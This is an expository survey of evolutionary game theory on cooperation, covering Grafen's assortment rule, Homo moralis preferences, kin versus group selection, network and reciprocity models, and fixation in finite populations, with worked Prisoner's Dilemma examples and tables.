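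### Playing against a duplicate

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact duplicate of yourself, who will almost certainly make the same choice. Evidential decision theorists think an agent should pick the act with the best expected outcome, given that the agent performs it, so they usually recommend cooperating. Causal decision theorists think an agent should pick the act that would cause the best expected outcome, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence, so they recommend defecting.

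Jeffrey's formula is the standard form of evidential decision theory. Skyrms, who helped to develop causal decision theory, did not take the formula's success in biology as support for cooperating. In evolutionary game theory, Skyrms writes, "the real players are the strategies", while individuals come and go. The conditional probabilities are the frequencies with which strategies meet. They determine how many offspring each strategy leaves, whether or not any player's move influences its partner's.

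With r = 0.6 and half the population cooperating, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors average 1.8, so cooperation spreads. Yet any single cooperator would gain by defecting if its partner's move stayed the same, getting 4.2 on average. The spread of cooperation in such a population therefore doesn't show that a person facing a duplicate ought to cooperate.

### Bergstrom's semi-Kantian rule

Bergstrom used the language of ethics to describe the result of selection among siblings. Two sisters produced asexually nearly always inherit the same strategy, so selection favours the strategy that does best when both use it. The sisters behave as if they followed Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, to act only on a principle that you could will everyone to follow. Sexually produced siblings are less alike, and behave as if each chose the action that would serve it best if its sibling had a one-half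 chance of copying it. Bergstrom calls this rule semi-Kantian. It maximises Grafen's payoff with r = 1/2.

Bergstrom contrasts this with a rule based on Hamilton's theory, "Love thy sibling half as well as thyself". Both rules add the direct effect of a new action on the player to half its effect on the sibling. The semi-Kantian rule measures the effect on a sibling that has also changed its action, while Hamilton's measures it on a sibling that has not. The two effects are equal in a donation game but can differ when there is synergy.

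Bergstrom illustrates the difference with a stag hunt. Two siblings who hunt a stag together get R each, a sibling who hunts a hare always gets 1, and one who hunts a stag alone gets 0. Suppose R is 2.5 and all siblings hunt hares. Under Hamilton's rule, a player who switched to the stag would score 0.5, its own 0 plus half of its sibling's 1. Staying with the hare scores 1.5, so nobody has a reason to switch. Under the semi-Kantian rule, switching scores 1.25 and staying scores 1. The semi-Kantian rule predicts correctly, because a rare dominant gene for stag hunting would spread. Half of its carriers' siblings also carry it, so carriers average 1.25.

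The comparison uses Nash equilibria, pairs of strategies in which each is a best reply to the other. Bergstrom proved that with positive synergy, every strategy that forms an equilibrium with itself under the semi-Kantian rule also does so under Hamilton's rule, which allows extra equilibria as well. With negative synergy, every strategy that forms an equilibrium with itself under Hamilton's rule also does so under the semi-Kantian rule, but Hamilton's rule can miss some of the semi-Kantian equilibria.

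Bergstrom also considered whether genes should fix actions or preferences. The two produce the same behaviour while conditions stay constant, so observers cannot distinguish them. When conditions change, individuals who can choose can adapt their actions, so genes that shape preferences are more likely to prosper.

### Preferences between selfishness and morality

In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Alger and Weibull (2013) let selection act directly on preferences. People in their model choose what their preferences favour, but the game's payoffs determine which preferences spread. A person may care about fairness, a partner's welfare or anything else that a continuous utility function can represent.

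One family of preferences stands out in the analysis. Alger and Weibull call a person with such preferences *Homo moralis*, who maximises

(1 − κ)E(I, J) + κE(I, I).

The first part of the formula is the person's own payoff, given what the partner does. The second is what the person would get if the partner acted the same way. The weight κ is the degree of morality, from 0 for a purely selfish person to 1 for a fully Kantian one. Alger and Weibull's main result is that selection favours a κ equal to the index of assortativity, which is r in Grafen's model. When κ equals r, the formula is the same as Grafen's payoff.

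A rare mutant earns exactly Grafen's payoff on average. Residents with κ = r already choose the strategy that maximises this payoff, so a mutant that acts differently can do no better. The theorem also requires the residents' best reply to be unique. If residents have other preferences that lead them to a single, different strategy, some mutant can invade, provided that for every possible strategy there is a type that always plays it.

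Alger and Weibull's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma adds 2 to each payoff in the textbook game. Players can randomise between cooperating and defecting. *Homo moralis* always defects if κ is at most 1/4 and always cooperates if κ is at least 2/3, the same limits as for players who inherit a probability of cooperating. Between these values, the probability of cooperating is (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ), which is 43% at κ = 0.4. If r is positive but below 1/4, selfish people and people with κ = r both defect, so selection favours neither.

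The result also covers unequal situations in which each person is equally likely to have either role. Suppose chance gives one person 8 units of wealth and the other 2, and the richer one may give some to the poorer. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, a fully Kantian person gives 3, leaving them equal. A person with κ = 1/2 gives about 1.33, and one with κ of 1/4 or less gives nothing.

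### What people know and whom they meet

Alger and Weibull assume that players cannot observe a partner's preferences but know how common each type is and how likely they are to meet it. They play an equilibrium based on those probabilities. If partners could see each other's preferences, a reputation for generosity or spite could change how others behave, and selection might favour different preferences.

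The model also takes the matching process as given, so people cannot choose their partners, leave them or imitate the outward signs of another type. Unlike Grafen's rule, the process need not produce the same assortment at every frequency. Only the limit of assortment as mutants become very rare matters.

Alger and Weibull show how people could meet their own type without recognising it. Suppose business students form partnerships after graduating, and a teacher changes the ethical views of 40 students in a class of 100. If a student with the new views partners with a classmate, the chance that the classmate shares those views is 39 in 99. If half of all partnerships form within a class and there are many classes, the index of assortativity is about 0.2.

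The same person may also meet different kinds of people in different settings. Alger and Weibull predict a high degree of morality in family life, where the index is high, and more selfish behaviour in an anonymous market. A fee or reward can change what people do by changing the payoffs, but if the matching stays the same, it doesn't change the degree of morality that selection favours.

### Which matrix matches the outcome of selection

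Okasha and Martens test the idea of a goal in a simpler setting, where players always cooperate or always defect and r is constant. They imagine two rational players with the same utility function, find the equilibria in which both use the same strategy, and compare these with the outcome of selection. A mixed equilibrium, in which both players randomise, corresponds to a population whose proportions of cooperators and defectors match the players' probabilities of cooperating and defecting.

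If utility is a player's own payoff, rational players always defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even when assortment causes selection to favour cooperation. If payoffs are additive and utility is given by the inclusive-fitness matrix, rational players do what selection does, because mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when rb > c and mutual defection is the only one when rb < c. The Grafen matrix works equally well, since the two matrices always agree in a donation game. Okasha and Martens therefore caution that, even in the additive case, inclusive fitness is not the only quantity that animals can appear to maximise.

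With synergy, the two matrices have different equilibria. Under the inclusive-fitness matrix, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if rb − c + (1 + r)d ≥ 0, and mutual defection is one if rb − c ≤ 0. Under the Grafen matrix, the conditions are rb − c + d ≥ 0 and rb − c + rd ≤ 0. When r is below 1, the Grafen conditions are also the conditions under which each strategy can resist invasion by the other, apart from borderline cases.

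The textbook game (b = 4, c = 1, d = −1) with r = 0.6 shows the difference. The entries below are for the actual payoffs, which are 1 higher than the payoffs in the b, c and d notation.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, inclusive-fitness matrix | 4.8 | 3 |
| Defector, inclusive-fitness matrix | 5 | 1.6 |
| Cooperator, Grafen matrix | 3 | 1.8 |
| Defector, Grafen matrix | 2.6 | 1 |

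In the Grafen matrix, cooperating is better in both columns, so rational players cooperate. Selection also leads to cooperation, because r is above both thresholds. In the inclusive-fitness matrix, a player facing a cooperator can raise its inclusive fitness from 4.8 to 5 by defecting, and the equilibrium is to cooperate 87.5% of the time. Yet when everyone cooperates, mutants that defect leave fewer offspring.

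The next table compares the two matrices in other cases, including the teamwork game (b = 3, c = 2, d = 1).

| Game | r | Inclusive-fitness equilibrium | Grafen equilibrium | Outcome of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.3 | Cooperate 15% of the time | Defect | Defection takes over |
| Textbook | 0.4 | Cooperate 43% of the time | Cooperate 33% of the time | Stable mixture, 33% cooperators |
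| Textbook | 0.6 | Cooperate 87.5% of the time | Cooperate | Cooperation takes over |
| Teamwork | 0.6 | Both cooperate, both defect, or both cooperate 12.5% of the time | Cooperate | Cooperation takes over |

The general form of Hamilton's rule can't be used to repair the inclusive-fitness matrix, because the rule's B and C change with x. Okasha and Martens argue that a goal is useful only if it stays fixed, since a goal that changed with gene frequencies would trivially fit any outcome. They allow a utility function to depend only on b, c, d and r.

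Allen, Nowak and Wilson claimed in 2013 that evolution does not generally maximise inclusive fitness or any other quantity. Okasha and Martens agree about inclusive fitness but find that players in their model appear to maximise Grafen's payoff. "Maximise" here means choosing a best reply to the partner, not raising the population's average payoff to its highest possible value. One consequence for field biologists is that an animal's behaviour can be well adapted even if it doesn't maximise the animal's own payoff plus r times its partner's.

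Okasha and Martens leave open whether the result extends to local interactions, several partners, populations divided into classes or more realistic genetics. The sibling models in which no single pattern of inheritance matches Grafen's rule suggest it often will not. The result also requires r to stay constant, because otherwise the goal would change as the population evolved.

As in the hawk-dove game, the inclusive-fitness matrix is more accurate if players inherit a probability of cooperating. It then gives the right answer in the textbook game at all three values of r in the table. It is still wrong in the teamwork game, because at r = 0.6 mutual defection is an equilibrium of the matrix, but full cooperators can invade a population of defectors.

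### Morality and altruism compared

In economics, an altruist maximises the sum of their own payoff and a fraction α of their partner's. When α = r, these sums form the inclusive-fitness matrix. Alger and Weibull argue that an altruist can behave very differently from *Homo moralis*. In one example, two people each choose A or B. If they choose the same move, both get nothing. Otherwise, the one who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. A fully Kantian visitor to a country where everyone plays A would choose at random, since that is the best rule for everyone to follow in the original game. A fully altruistic or selfish visitor would always play B. The locals would therefore earn twice as much from a selfish visitor as from a Kantian one.

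Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, challenged the idea that selection favours morality over altruism when the two lead to different behaviour. They began with a counterexample to Alger and Weibull's theorem. Two people contribute effort to a shared product that depends more on the larger contribution than on the smaller. With r = 1/2, the supposedly stable moral type contributes 1.5 and gets 3.75. A mutant that chooses at random between 1.45 and 1.55 averages about 3.751, because it sometimes contributes more than its partner. Akdeniz and colleagues consider this a minor flaw in the theorem that can be repaired by restricting the possible mutants.

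Their larger objection concerns people who randomise. Such a person can imagine a partner either copying the actual move or randomising independently with the same probabilities. In the textbook game with r = 0.4, a moral person who imagines a copied move cooperates one third of the time, as in the Grafen matrix. One who imagines independent randomising cooperates 43% of the time, as does a population of altruists with α = 0.4.

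In a population of the first kind of moralist, everyone averages about 1.889, while a few altruists would average about 1.898 and so could invade. The second kind can resist invasion, but behaves just like the altruists in this game. Alger and Weibull use the second version in their analysis of games with a finite number of moves, so this objection doesn't affect their figures for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it does weaken the claim that selection favours morality over altruism.

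Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, proved that every equilibrium among moralists of the second kind is also an equilibrium among altruists, but the reverse is not true when synergy is positive. In the teamwork game with r = 0.6, altruists can get stuck in mutual defection and earn 2 each. A few moralists would cooperate, earn 2.4 on average and invade. Morality can therefore still have an advantage over altruism when a population has to escape a bad equilibrium.

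In their 2023 paper, Akdeniz and colleagues also found a loophole in Alger and Weibull's definition of stability. A type counts as stable if it does better than mutants in every equilibrium, so it also counts as stable if no equilibrium exists. Alger and Weibull acknowledge this case in a footnote. Akdeniz and colleagues object that the type is then called stable without any comparison of payoffs.

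Akdeniz and colleagues also doubt that assortment and hidden preferences explain why morality evolved in humans. Human populations do not have unusually high genetic assortment, although people recognise kin well and culture can bring similar people together. Human morality extends to strangers, with whom relatedness is zero. And Alger and Weibull's result depends on preferences that partners cannot observe, but people are usually better than other animals at working out what others want.

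## 2006 to 2012: comparison with reciprocity, networks and group selection

People also help unrelated strangers, which kinship cannot explain. In 2006, Martin Nowak reduced five explanations of cooperation to simple rules for the donation game. In *Transforming the Dilemma* (2007), Taylor and Nowak extended these rules to every Prisoner's Dilemma and gave each explanation its own payoff matrix, which works the same way as Grafen's.

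In kin selection, the players are genetic relatives. In direct reciprocity, the same two players meet repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability w. In indirect reciprocity, a player knows its partner's reputation with probability q. In group selection, m groups of up to n members compete with one another. In network reciprocity, each player interacts only with k fixed neighbours.

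All five matrices have the same entries as Grafen's for matched pairs, R for two cooperators and P for two defectors. (This requires averaging the payoffs for direct reciprocity over the rounds and dividing those for group selection by m + n.) Only the entries for mixed pairs differ.

| | Cooperator meets defector | Defector meets cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| Grafen's pairing rule | rR + (1 − r)S | rP + (1 − r)T |
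| Kin selection | (S + rT)/(1 + r) | (T + rS)/(1 + r) |
| Direct reciprocity | wP + (1 − w)S | wP + (1 − w)T |
| Indirect reciprocity | qP + (1 − q)S | qP + (1 − q)T |
| Group selection | (mR + nS)/(m + n) | (mP + nT)/(m + n) |
| Network reciprocity | S + H | T − H |

In the last row, H = [(k + 1)(R − P) − T + S] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)], for networks with more than two neighbours per player.

### Two matrices for kin selection

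Taylor and Nowak cite Grafen's 1979 paper, but their matrix for kin selection is the inclusive-fitness matrix with every entry divided by 1 + r. The division brings the payoffs in a uniform population back to R and P without changing which strategy does better.

The thresholds therefore differ from Grafen's. Each formula has the same numerator as before, but the two denominators have changed places.

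| | Rare cooperators invade if r exceeds | Cooperators keep defectors out if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Grafen | (P − S)/(R − S) | (T − R)/(T − P) |
| Taylor and Nowak | (P − S)/(T − P) | (T − R)/(R − S) |
| Grafen, textbook game | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Taylor and Nowak, textbook game | 1/4 | 2/3 |

The two denominators are equal when R + P equals T + S, so the matrices agree for every donation game. For the textbook game (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), they disagree when r is between 1/4 and 2/3. Taylor and Nowak's matrix has the same equilibria as the inclusive-fitness matrix, so it gives stable mixtures with 15% cooperators at r = 0.3 and 87.5% at r = 0.6.

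Neither mixture would last if like met like with probability r. With 15% cooperators and r = 0.3, cooperators average a payoff of about 1.22 and defectors 1.42, so cooperators die out. With 87.5% cooperators and r = 0.6, cooperators average 2.85 and defectors 2.40, so cooperators take over. Taylor and Nowak's players always cooperate or always defect, so Grafen's matrix is the right one for them.

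Both matrices do imply that, between the thresholds, the two types coexist if R + P is less than T + S, as it is in the textbook game, and that each type is stable once common if R + P is greater. Taylor and Nowak state this correctly in their introduction and in their diagram of the outcomes, but swap the two cases in their conclusion.

### Competing groups

The group-selection matrix, which comes from a 2006 model by Arne Traulsen and Nowak, is the Grafen matrix with r = m/(m + n). In the model, players interact with others in their group, those with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and offspring join their parent's group. When a group reaches its maximum size n, it usually loses a random member, but occasionally it splits in two, in which case a randomly chosen group dies out.

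Splits are so rare that one strategy nearly always takes over a group before the group divides. A new cooperative strategy must therefore first spread through its own group, where it plays the original game against defectors and is at a disadvantage. If it takes over by luck, its group then has to outcompete the others. A group of cooperators grows at a rate that depends on R, and a group of defectors at a rate that depends on P, whatever the other groups contain.

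Taylor and Nowak assume weak selection, so payoffs affect reproduction only slightly. The fixation probability is the chance that one mutant's strategy eventually takes over a finite population. Under weak selection, each contest affects this probability roughly in proportion to the number of competitors, n within a group and m between groups. Weighting the two contests' payoffs by n and m and adding them gives the matrix.

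So this r does not measure how often like meets like. It measures how much of the selection takes place between uniform groups, where everyone has a partner of its own type, compared with selection inside mixed ones. More groups raise r, and larger groups lower it. For the textbook game with groups of 20, defection stops being stable once there are more than 10 groups, and cooperation becomes stable once there are more than 20. In a donation game, rb > c becomes

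b/c > 1 + n/m.

### One process or two

Traulsen and Nowak presented group selection as different from kin selection, and wrote that it would be interesting to see whether the methods of kin selection could reproduce their results. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007) responded in *Group selection and kin selection* by deriving the condition for the donation game from inclusive fitness. They also covered migration, which adds the effective number of migrants per group to the value that b/c must exceed. With 100 groups of 10, b/c must exceed 1.1 if nobody migrates and 2.1 if there is one effective migrant per group.

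Their derivation splits the process at the same point as the original. Within a group, only the cost to the helper affects the result, so selection opposes helping. By the time groups compete, all members of a group descend from one ancestor and their relatedness is 1, so helping gains b − c. If the within-group effect is weighted by n and the between-group effect by m, helping spreads when m(b − c) exceeds nc, the same condition as before. A biologist might therefore call two different quantities in the model r. One is the relatedness within groups, which is 1. The other is the value that fits the Grafen matrix, m/(m + n), which is 0.91 for 100 groups of 10.

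Lehmann and colleagues then changed the life cycle so that all adults reproduce at once and die, and groups divide in every generation. Relatedness is then below 1, because migrants arrive before a single lineage can take over a group. With 1,000 groups of 10 and a migration rate of 0.1%, relatedness is 0.973 and helping spreads if b/c exceeds 1.03, close to 1/0.973. Helping does well in both models because whole groups compete across the population and neighbours do not compete for the same local places, so the cancellation that Taylor found in 1992 does not occur. Lehmann and colleagues concluded that the two models differ only in their life-history assumptions, and that kin selection operates whenever individuals interact locally and disperse little.

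Taylor and Nowak replied that deriving a result in a second way does not make two processes the same. They regarded inclusive fitness, like game theory, as a way of calculating the effects of selection, not a cause of cooperation. They argued that kin selection can occur without group selection, as when animals recognise and help their kin in a population with no groups. Group selection can also occur without kin selection, as when cultural groups compete even though their members are not genetic relatives. They also objected that Lehmann and colleagues had covered only the donation game, using a method that works only when R + P equals T + S, whereas Traulsen and Nowak had results for any payoffs.

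The last objection is correct, but it concerns the method, not whether the processes differ. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (2012) reaches a similar result for another model of competing groups. When altruism's effects on fitness are linear, Hamilton's rule gives the condition for it to invade, but one of the most widely used kin-selection methods gives wrong answers in some realistic cases where the effects are nonlinear.

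For additive payoffs, the kin-selection and group-selection descriptions of Traulsen and Nowak's model make the same predictions, so no experiment on such a population could decide between them. The rest of the dispute is about what counts as kin. Both sides define kin selection by genetic ancestry, which leaves out groups that share a culture. Under Hamilton's later statistical measure of relatedness, people who have copied the same behaviour are related for that behaviour, so Taylor and Nowak's cultural example would no longer separate kin selection from group selection.

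### Neighbours on a network

In 2006, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied players who occupy fixed positions in a network and play the donation game with every neighbour. A cooperator pays c for each neighbour and gives each one b. In each step of their main model, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. This rule is called death–birth updating. Cooperation does better than chance if

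b/c > k.

Taylor and Nowak's matrix leads to the same rule. For the donation game,

H = [kb − (k + 2)c] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The matrix entries for a cooperator are b − c and H − c, and those for a defector are b − H and 0. The cooperator's advantage is H − c in both columns, so cooperation spreads if H exceeds c. Multiplying both sides by (k + 1)(k − 2), which equals k² − k − 2, gives

kb − (k + 2)c > (k² − k − 2)c.

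The terms in kc and 2c cancel, leaving kb > k²c, or b/c > k. This is Grafen's threshold with r = 1/k. With b = 4 and c = 1, cooperation spreads if players have three neighbours but not if they have five.

Ohtsuki and colleagues explain the rule by comparing a cooperator and a defector on either side of an empty place. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because offspring settle next to their parents, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among those neighbours than the defector has. It therefore receives b more but loses c for each of its k neighbours, including the one that died, so its advantage is b − kc.

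This also shows why the rule is stricter than the amount of assortment suggests. One extra cooperator among k − 1 neighbours means an index of assortativity of 1/(k − 1). With four neighbours, the index is 1/3, and Hamilton's rule with r = 1/3 would require b to exceed 3c. But b must actually exceed 4c, because the cooperator also helped the neighbour whose place is now empty, and that neighbour had helped both competitors or neither.

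The result depends heavily on how players replace one another.

| Updating rule | What happens in each step | Cooperation succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | A random player dies, and its neighbours compete for the place | b/c > k |
| Imitation | A random player keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, with chances proportional to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth–death | A player reproduces with a chance proportional to fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour | Never |

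Under birth–death updating, the competition that matters is between a neighbouring cooperator and defector. The cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours, but the defector has the cooperator itself as a neighbour, so both receive the same amount of help. Only the cooperator loses fitness by helping, so the defector does better. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016), in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs*, proved for weak selection that no starting arrangement of cooperators changes this result, as long as everyone has the same number of neighbours. As in Taylor's model of limited dispersal, clustering alone is not enough to favour cooperation if neighbours compete too closely.

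Synergy can also undo the benefit of a network. With the textbook payoffs and three neighbours, H is 0.75. A cooperator then gets 0.75 against a defector, less than the 1 for mutual defection, and a defector gets 4.25 against a cooperator, more than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Defection therefore takes over, as it does with any larger number of neighbours. The donation game with the same b and c but no synergy favours cooperation with three neighbours.

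Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, describe a way to summarise population structure with one number, σ. If selection is weak and mutation keeps both strategies in the population, cooperators are the more common type in the long run when

σR + S > T + σP.

For death–birth updating with k neighbours, σ is (k + 1)/(k − 1). Grafen's payoffs in a population where half are cooperators give the same inequality with σ = (1 + r)/(1 − r), and the two values of σ are equal when r = 1/k. So Grafen's rule with r = 1/k correctly predicts which strategy is more common on such a network, even with synergy, although it may not predict every threshold. For cooperators to be more common in the textbook game, σ must be more than 2.5, but even with three neighbours it is only 2.

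The rule b/c > k assumes weak selection, a large population and the same number of neighbours for every player. Ohtsuki and colleagues checked it with a million simulation runs for each case, in populations of 100 and 500. It held well as a minimum requirement, but the match was worse on irregular networks with an average of ten neighbours. The rule can fail completely, as it does on a star, where one central player is connected to all the others and they are connected only to that player. The average number of neighbours is below 2, but Nowak and colleagues report that σ is 1, the same as for a large population that mixes at random, so cooperators are never the more common type in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

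The threshold also depends on how often each player updates their strategy. *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* finds that the threshold for large networks is close to the average number of neighbours if everyone updates equally often. It falls if players with more neighbours update less often than those with fewer, and rises if they update more often.

### Repeated meetings and reputations

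Direct reciprocity does not need cooperators to live near one another or share ancestors. In Taylor and Nowak's model, cooperators play tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying their partner's previous move, while defectors defect in every round. Another round follows with probability w, so a pair plays 1/(1 − w) rounds on average.

Two tit-for-tat players get R in every round. A tit-for-tat player that meets a defector gets S in the first round and P in all later ones, for an expected total of S + wP/(1 − w). Dividing by the average number of rounds gives the matrix entry, wP + (1 − w)S.

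The defector's entry against a cooperator is the same as Grafen's, with w instead of r. In both models, exploitation sometimes fails and the defector gets P instead of T. Cooperation therefore keeps defectors out under the same condition,

w > (T − R)/(T − P).

In the textbook game, w must exceed 1/2, so pairs must play more than two rounds on average.

Assortment and repetition differ in how they change the cooperator's entry against a defector. Under Grafen's rule, assortment replaces S with R, the reward for meeting another cooperator. Repetition replaces S only with P, because a tit-for-tat player defects after its first loss to a defector. Its average payoff stays below the P that defectors get from one another, so defection is stable and rare cooperators cannot invade at any w below 1.

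With w = 0.9, for example, a tit-for-tat player gets 0.9 against a defector, and a defector gets 1.4 against a tit-for-tat player. Tit-for-tat does better than defection when cooperators make up more than about 6% of the population, and worse when they make up less. Repetition therefore turns the game into a stag hunt. In Grafen's model with r = 0.9, cooperation would take over from any starting share of cooperators.

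Indirect reciprocity has the same algebra as direct reciprocity, with q, the probability of knowing a partner's reputation, in place of w. Cooperators help unless they know that their partner is a defector, so a defector exploits them with probability 1 − q and otherwise gets P. In the textbook game, knowing everyone's reputation half the time protects cooperation as well as playing two rounds. Indirect reciprocity also has the same weakness, since recognising defectors doesn't help a cooperator who meets only defectors. Taylor and Nowak point out that both kinds of reciprocity need players who can adjust their behaviour, whereas kin selection, group selection and networks can support players who always cooperate.

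### Mechanism or result

Taylor and Nowak considered whether one principle unites the five explanations, and named assortment as that principle. But they saw assortment as the "consequence of a mechanism", not a mechanism itself, so for them the important question is how it arises.

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, made assortment central to the theory. They split each player's payoff into the part that comes from its own behaviour and the part that comes from the behaviour of others. A gene for costly helping can spread only if its carriers receive more help from others than non-carriers do, by enough to make up for what they lose by helping. Those who help them need not carry the same gene.

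Fletcher and Doebeli illustrate this with bacteria that can produce a useful enzyme through either of two genes, A or B. An experimenter always pairs carriers of A with carriers of B, and pairs the remaining bacteria with each other. Both genes can spread, although carriers of the same gene never help each other. This could not happen in Grafen's model, because players of the same type always behave in the same way. Fletcher and Doebeli's version also applies to cooperation between different species.

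A public goods game shows that assortment matters even when a cooperator gets back more than it gives up. Suppose a cooperator in a group of four gives up 1 unit to produce 6, which all four members share equally. Its own share is 1.5, so cooperation spreads if groups form at random. But if every group has exactly one cooperator, each cooperator nets 0.5 and each defector gets 1.5. Cooperators then never meet each other, a case that Grafen's rule does not cover.

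Fletcher and Doebeli also count tit-for-tat as a source of assortment, because it directs help towards those who help even when players are paired at random. In Taylor and Nowak's model, if a fraction x of the population plays tit-for-tat, those players receive help in a fraction x of their rounds and defectors in a fraction (1 − w)x, a difference of wx. With w = 0.9, the difference is 45 percentage points when half the population plays tit-for-tat, but less than 1 point when only 1% does. Under Grafen's rule the difference is r at every x, which is why assorted cooperators can invade when they are rare and reciprocators cannot.

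*Pathways to social evolution* argues, against Fletcher and Doebeli, that relatedness and reciprocity have distinct effects that one measure of assortment cannot easily capture. In its model of a long repeated donation game, players copy their partner's last move with probability ρ and otherwise follow an inherited preference. With assortment r, a preference for cooperation spreads if

b/c > (1 + rρ)/(r + ρ).

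If r is 1/4 and ρ is 1/2, b/c must exceed 1.5. Adding r and ρ would give a threshold of 1.33, which is too low because copying changes the balance only between partners with different preferences, and assortment makes such pairs less common.

Rosas (2010), in *Beyond inclusive fitness?*, replied that Fletcher and Doebeli's approach implies a new concept of altruism, under which reciprocal helping is genuinely altruistic. This part of the disagreement is mostly about terminology. Fletcher and Doebeli call assortment the basic mechanism of altruism, but they agree with Taylor and Nowak that the real problem is finding what produces it. The source of assortment also affects predictions, because a biologist who knows only that cooperators currently receive 10 percentage points more help than defectors cannot tell whether cooperators could have invaded when rare.

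### A little assortment and many rounds

Since assortment helps rare cooperators and repetition protects common ones, the two should work well together. Suppose that Grafen's pairing rule decides who plays the repeated game with whom. Rare tit-for-tat players then invade a population of defectors if

r(R − P) > (1 − r)(1 − w)(P − S).

The left side is what they gain from meeting each other, and the right side is what they lose in the first round against defectors. The next table shows the results for the textbook game.

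| w | Average number of rounds | Share of cooperators needed at r = 0 | r needed for rare cooperators to invade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Cooperation always dies out | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.9% | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.5% | 0.005 |

*Evolution of Cooperation* combines the two in a similar way, where w is the probability that players know their partner's strategy. In a donation game with b = 1.65 and c = 1, r must exceed 0.61 for cooperators to invade when w is 0, but only 0.43 when w is 0.5.

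These calculations allow only one kind of reciprocator. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, allowed an unlimited range of strategies to evolve, including any that a finite set of rules can describe. They found that with repetition alone, populations switched indefinitely between cooperation and defection and spent substantially more time defecting.

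The cause was a process called indirect invasion. Every strategy has neutral mutants, which do exactly as well as the residents and can spread by chance. In a population of tit-for-tat players, mutants that always cooperate get R in every round like everyone else. With the textbook payoffs and w = 0.9, defectors can invade once these mutants make up more than 44% of the population. Defection can break down in a similar way. A strategy that defects first and then copies its partner is neutral among defectors, but once it is common, more cooperative strategies can take over.

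Van Veelen and colleagues found high levels of cooperation with only a small amount of assortment, mostly among players who respond to what their partners do. The payoffs in the textbook game may explain this. At w = 0.9 and r = 0.1, tit-for-tat can invade defectors without a neutral strategy having to spread first. Cooperation is also harder to displace, because the share of unconditional cooperators that lets defectors invade rises from 44% to 51%.

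More repetition can reduce cooperation in strongly structured populations, where players would cooperate even without repetition, according to *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), a release from the Max Planck Society. Reciprocity can protect a population of defectors from invasion in much the same way as it protects cooperators. García's recipe for human cooperation was "a bit of structure and a lot of repetition".

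Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, found that frequent mutation, like assortment, can prevent defectors from staying dominant in a population. In earlier models with rare mutation, players who remembered one round reached high levels of cooperation only if b/c exceeded 2. At intermediate mutation rates, a ratio barely above 1 was enough, because new strategies kept appearing and the population never became uniform enough for defection to be stable.

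## 2015 to 2020: finite populations and competing groups

The replicator equation assumes a population so large that chance averages out, so cooperators' share always rises if they have the higher average payoff. In a population of 100, though, a cooperator with a high payoff may die before it reproduces, and a few lucky defectors may produce most of the offspring. Between 2015 and 2020, theorists studied Grafen's pairing rule in small populations and in large populations whose groups compete with each other.

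### What chance changes

The usual model of chance in a small population is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced in 1958. The population always has N members. At each step one member, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, reproduces, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen member. The number of cooperators can therefore change by at most one per step.

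Without mutation, one strategy always takes over eventually, because random changes bring the number of cooperators to 0 or N. A mixture that is stable under the replicator equation may last a very long time in a finite population, but it isn't permanent. Theorists therefore compare the strategies' fixation probabilities. A strategy's fixation probability is the chance that it takes over the population after starting as a single mutant. This chance is 1/N when the strategies have equal fitness, because every member is then equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population.

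If mutations are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in full cooperation or full defection. Let ρC be the fixation probability of one cooperator among defectors, and ρD that of one defector among cooperators. If mutations are equally common in both directions, everyone cooperates for a fraction ρC/(ρC + ρD) of the time, so full cooperation is more common than full defection when ρC > ρD.

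### Families in a finite population

Allen and Nowak (2015), in *Games among relatives revisited*, interpreted r as the fraction of games that individuals play with their siblings. In their model, N adults each produce many offspring asexually. The offspring play their remaining games with random members of the population. All the adults then die, and N of the offspring replace them, with chances that depend on fitness.

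Under weak selection, a cooperator in this model has a higher fixation probability than a defector if

(1 + r)(R − P) > (1 − r)(T − S),

which is the same as

r > (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S).

In a donation game, this condition is rb > c. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), r must exceed 3/7, or about 0.43. In an infinite population with the same payoffs, rare cooperators can invade once r passes 1/3, and cooperators can keep defectors out once r passes 1/2. The 3/7 threshold lies between these values, at the r where the infinite population's stable mixture is half cooperators.

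The condition depends slightly on when a mutation arises. If it arises in a parent, all of that parent's offspring carry it, and the condition above applies. If it arises in a single offspring, that mutant has no mutant siblings to play with. Izquierdo and colleagues raised the same difficulty about lone mutants in Grafen's model. In the family model, r in the condition then becomes r(N − 1)/N. This raises the threshold for the textbook game to 0.48 with 10 adults, but only to 0.433 with 100.

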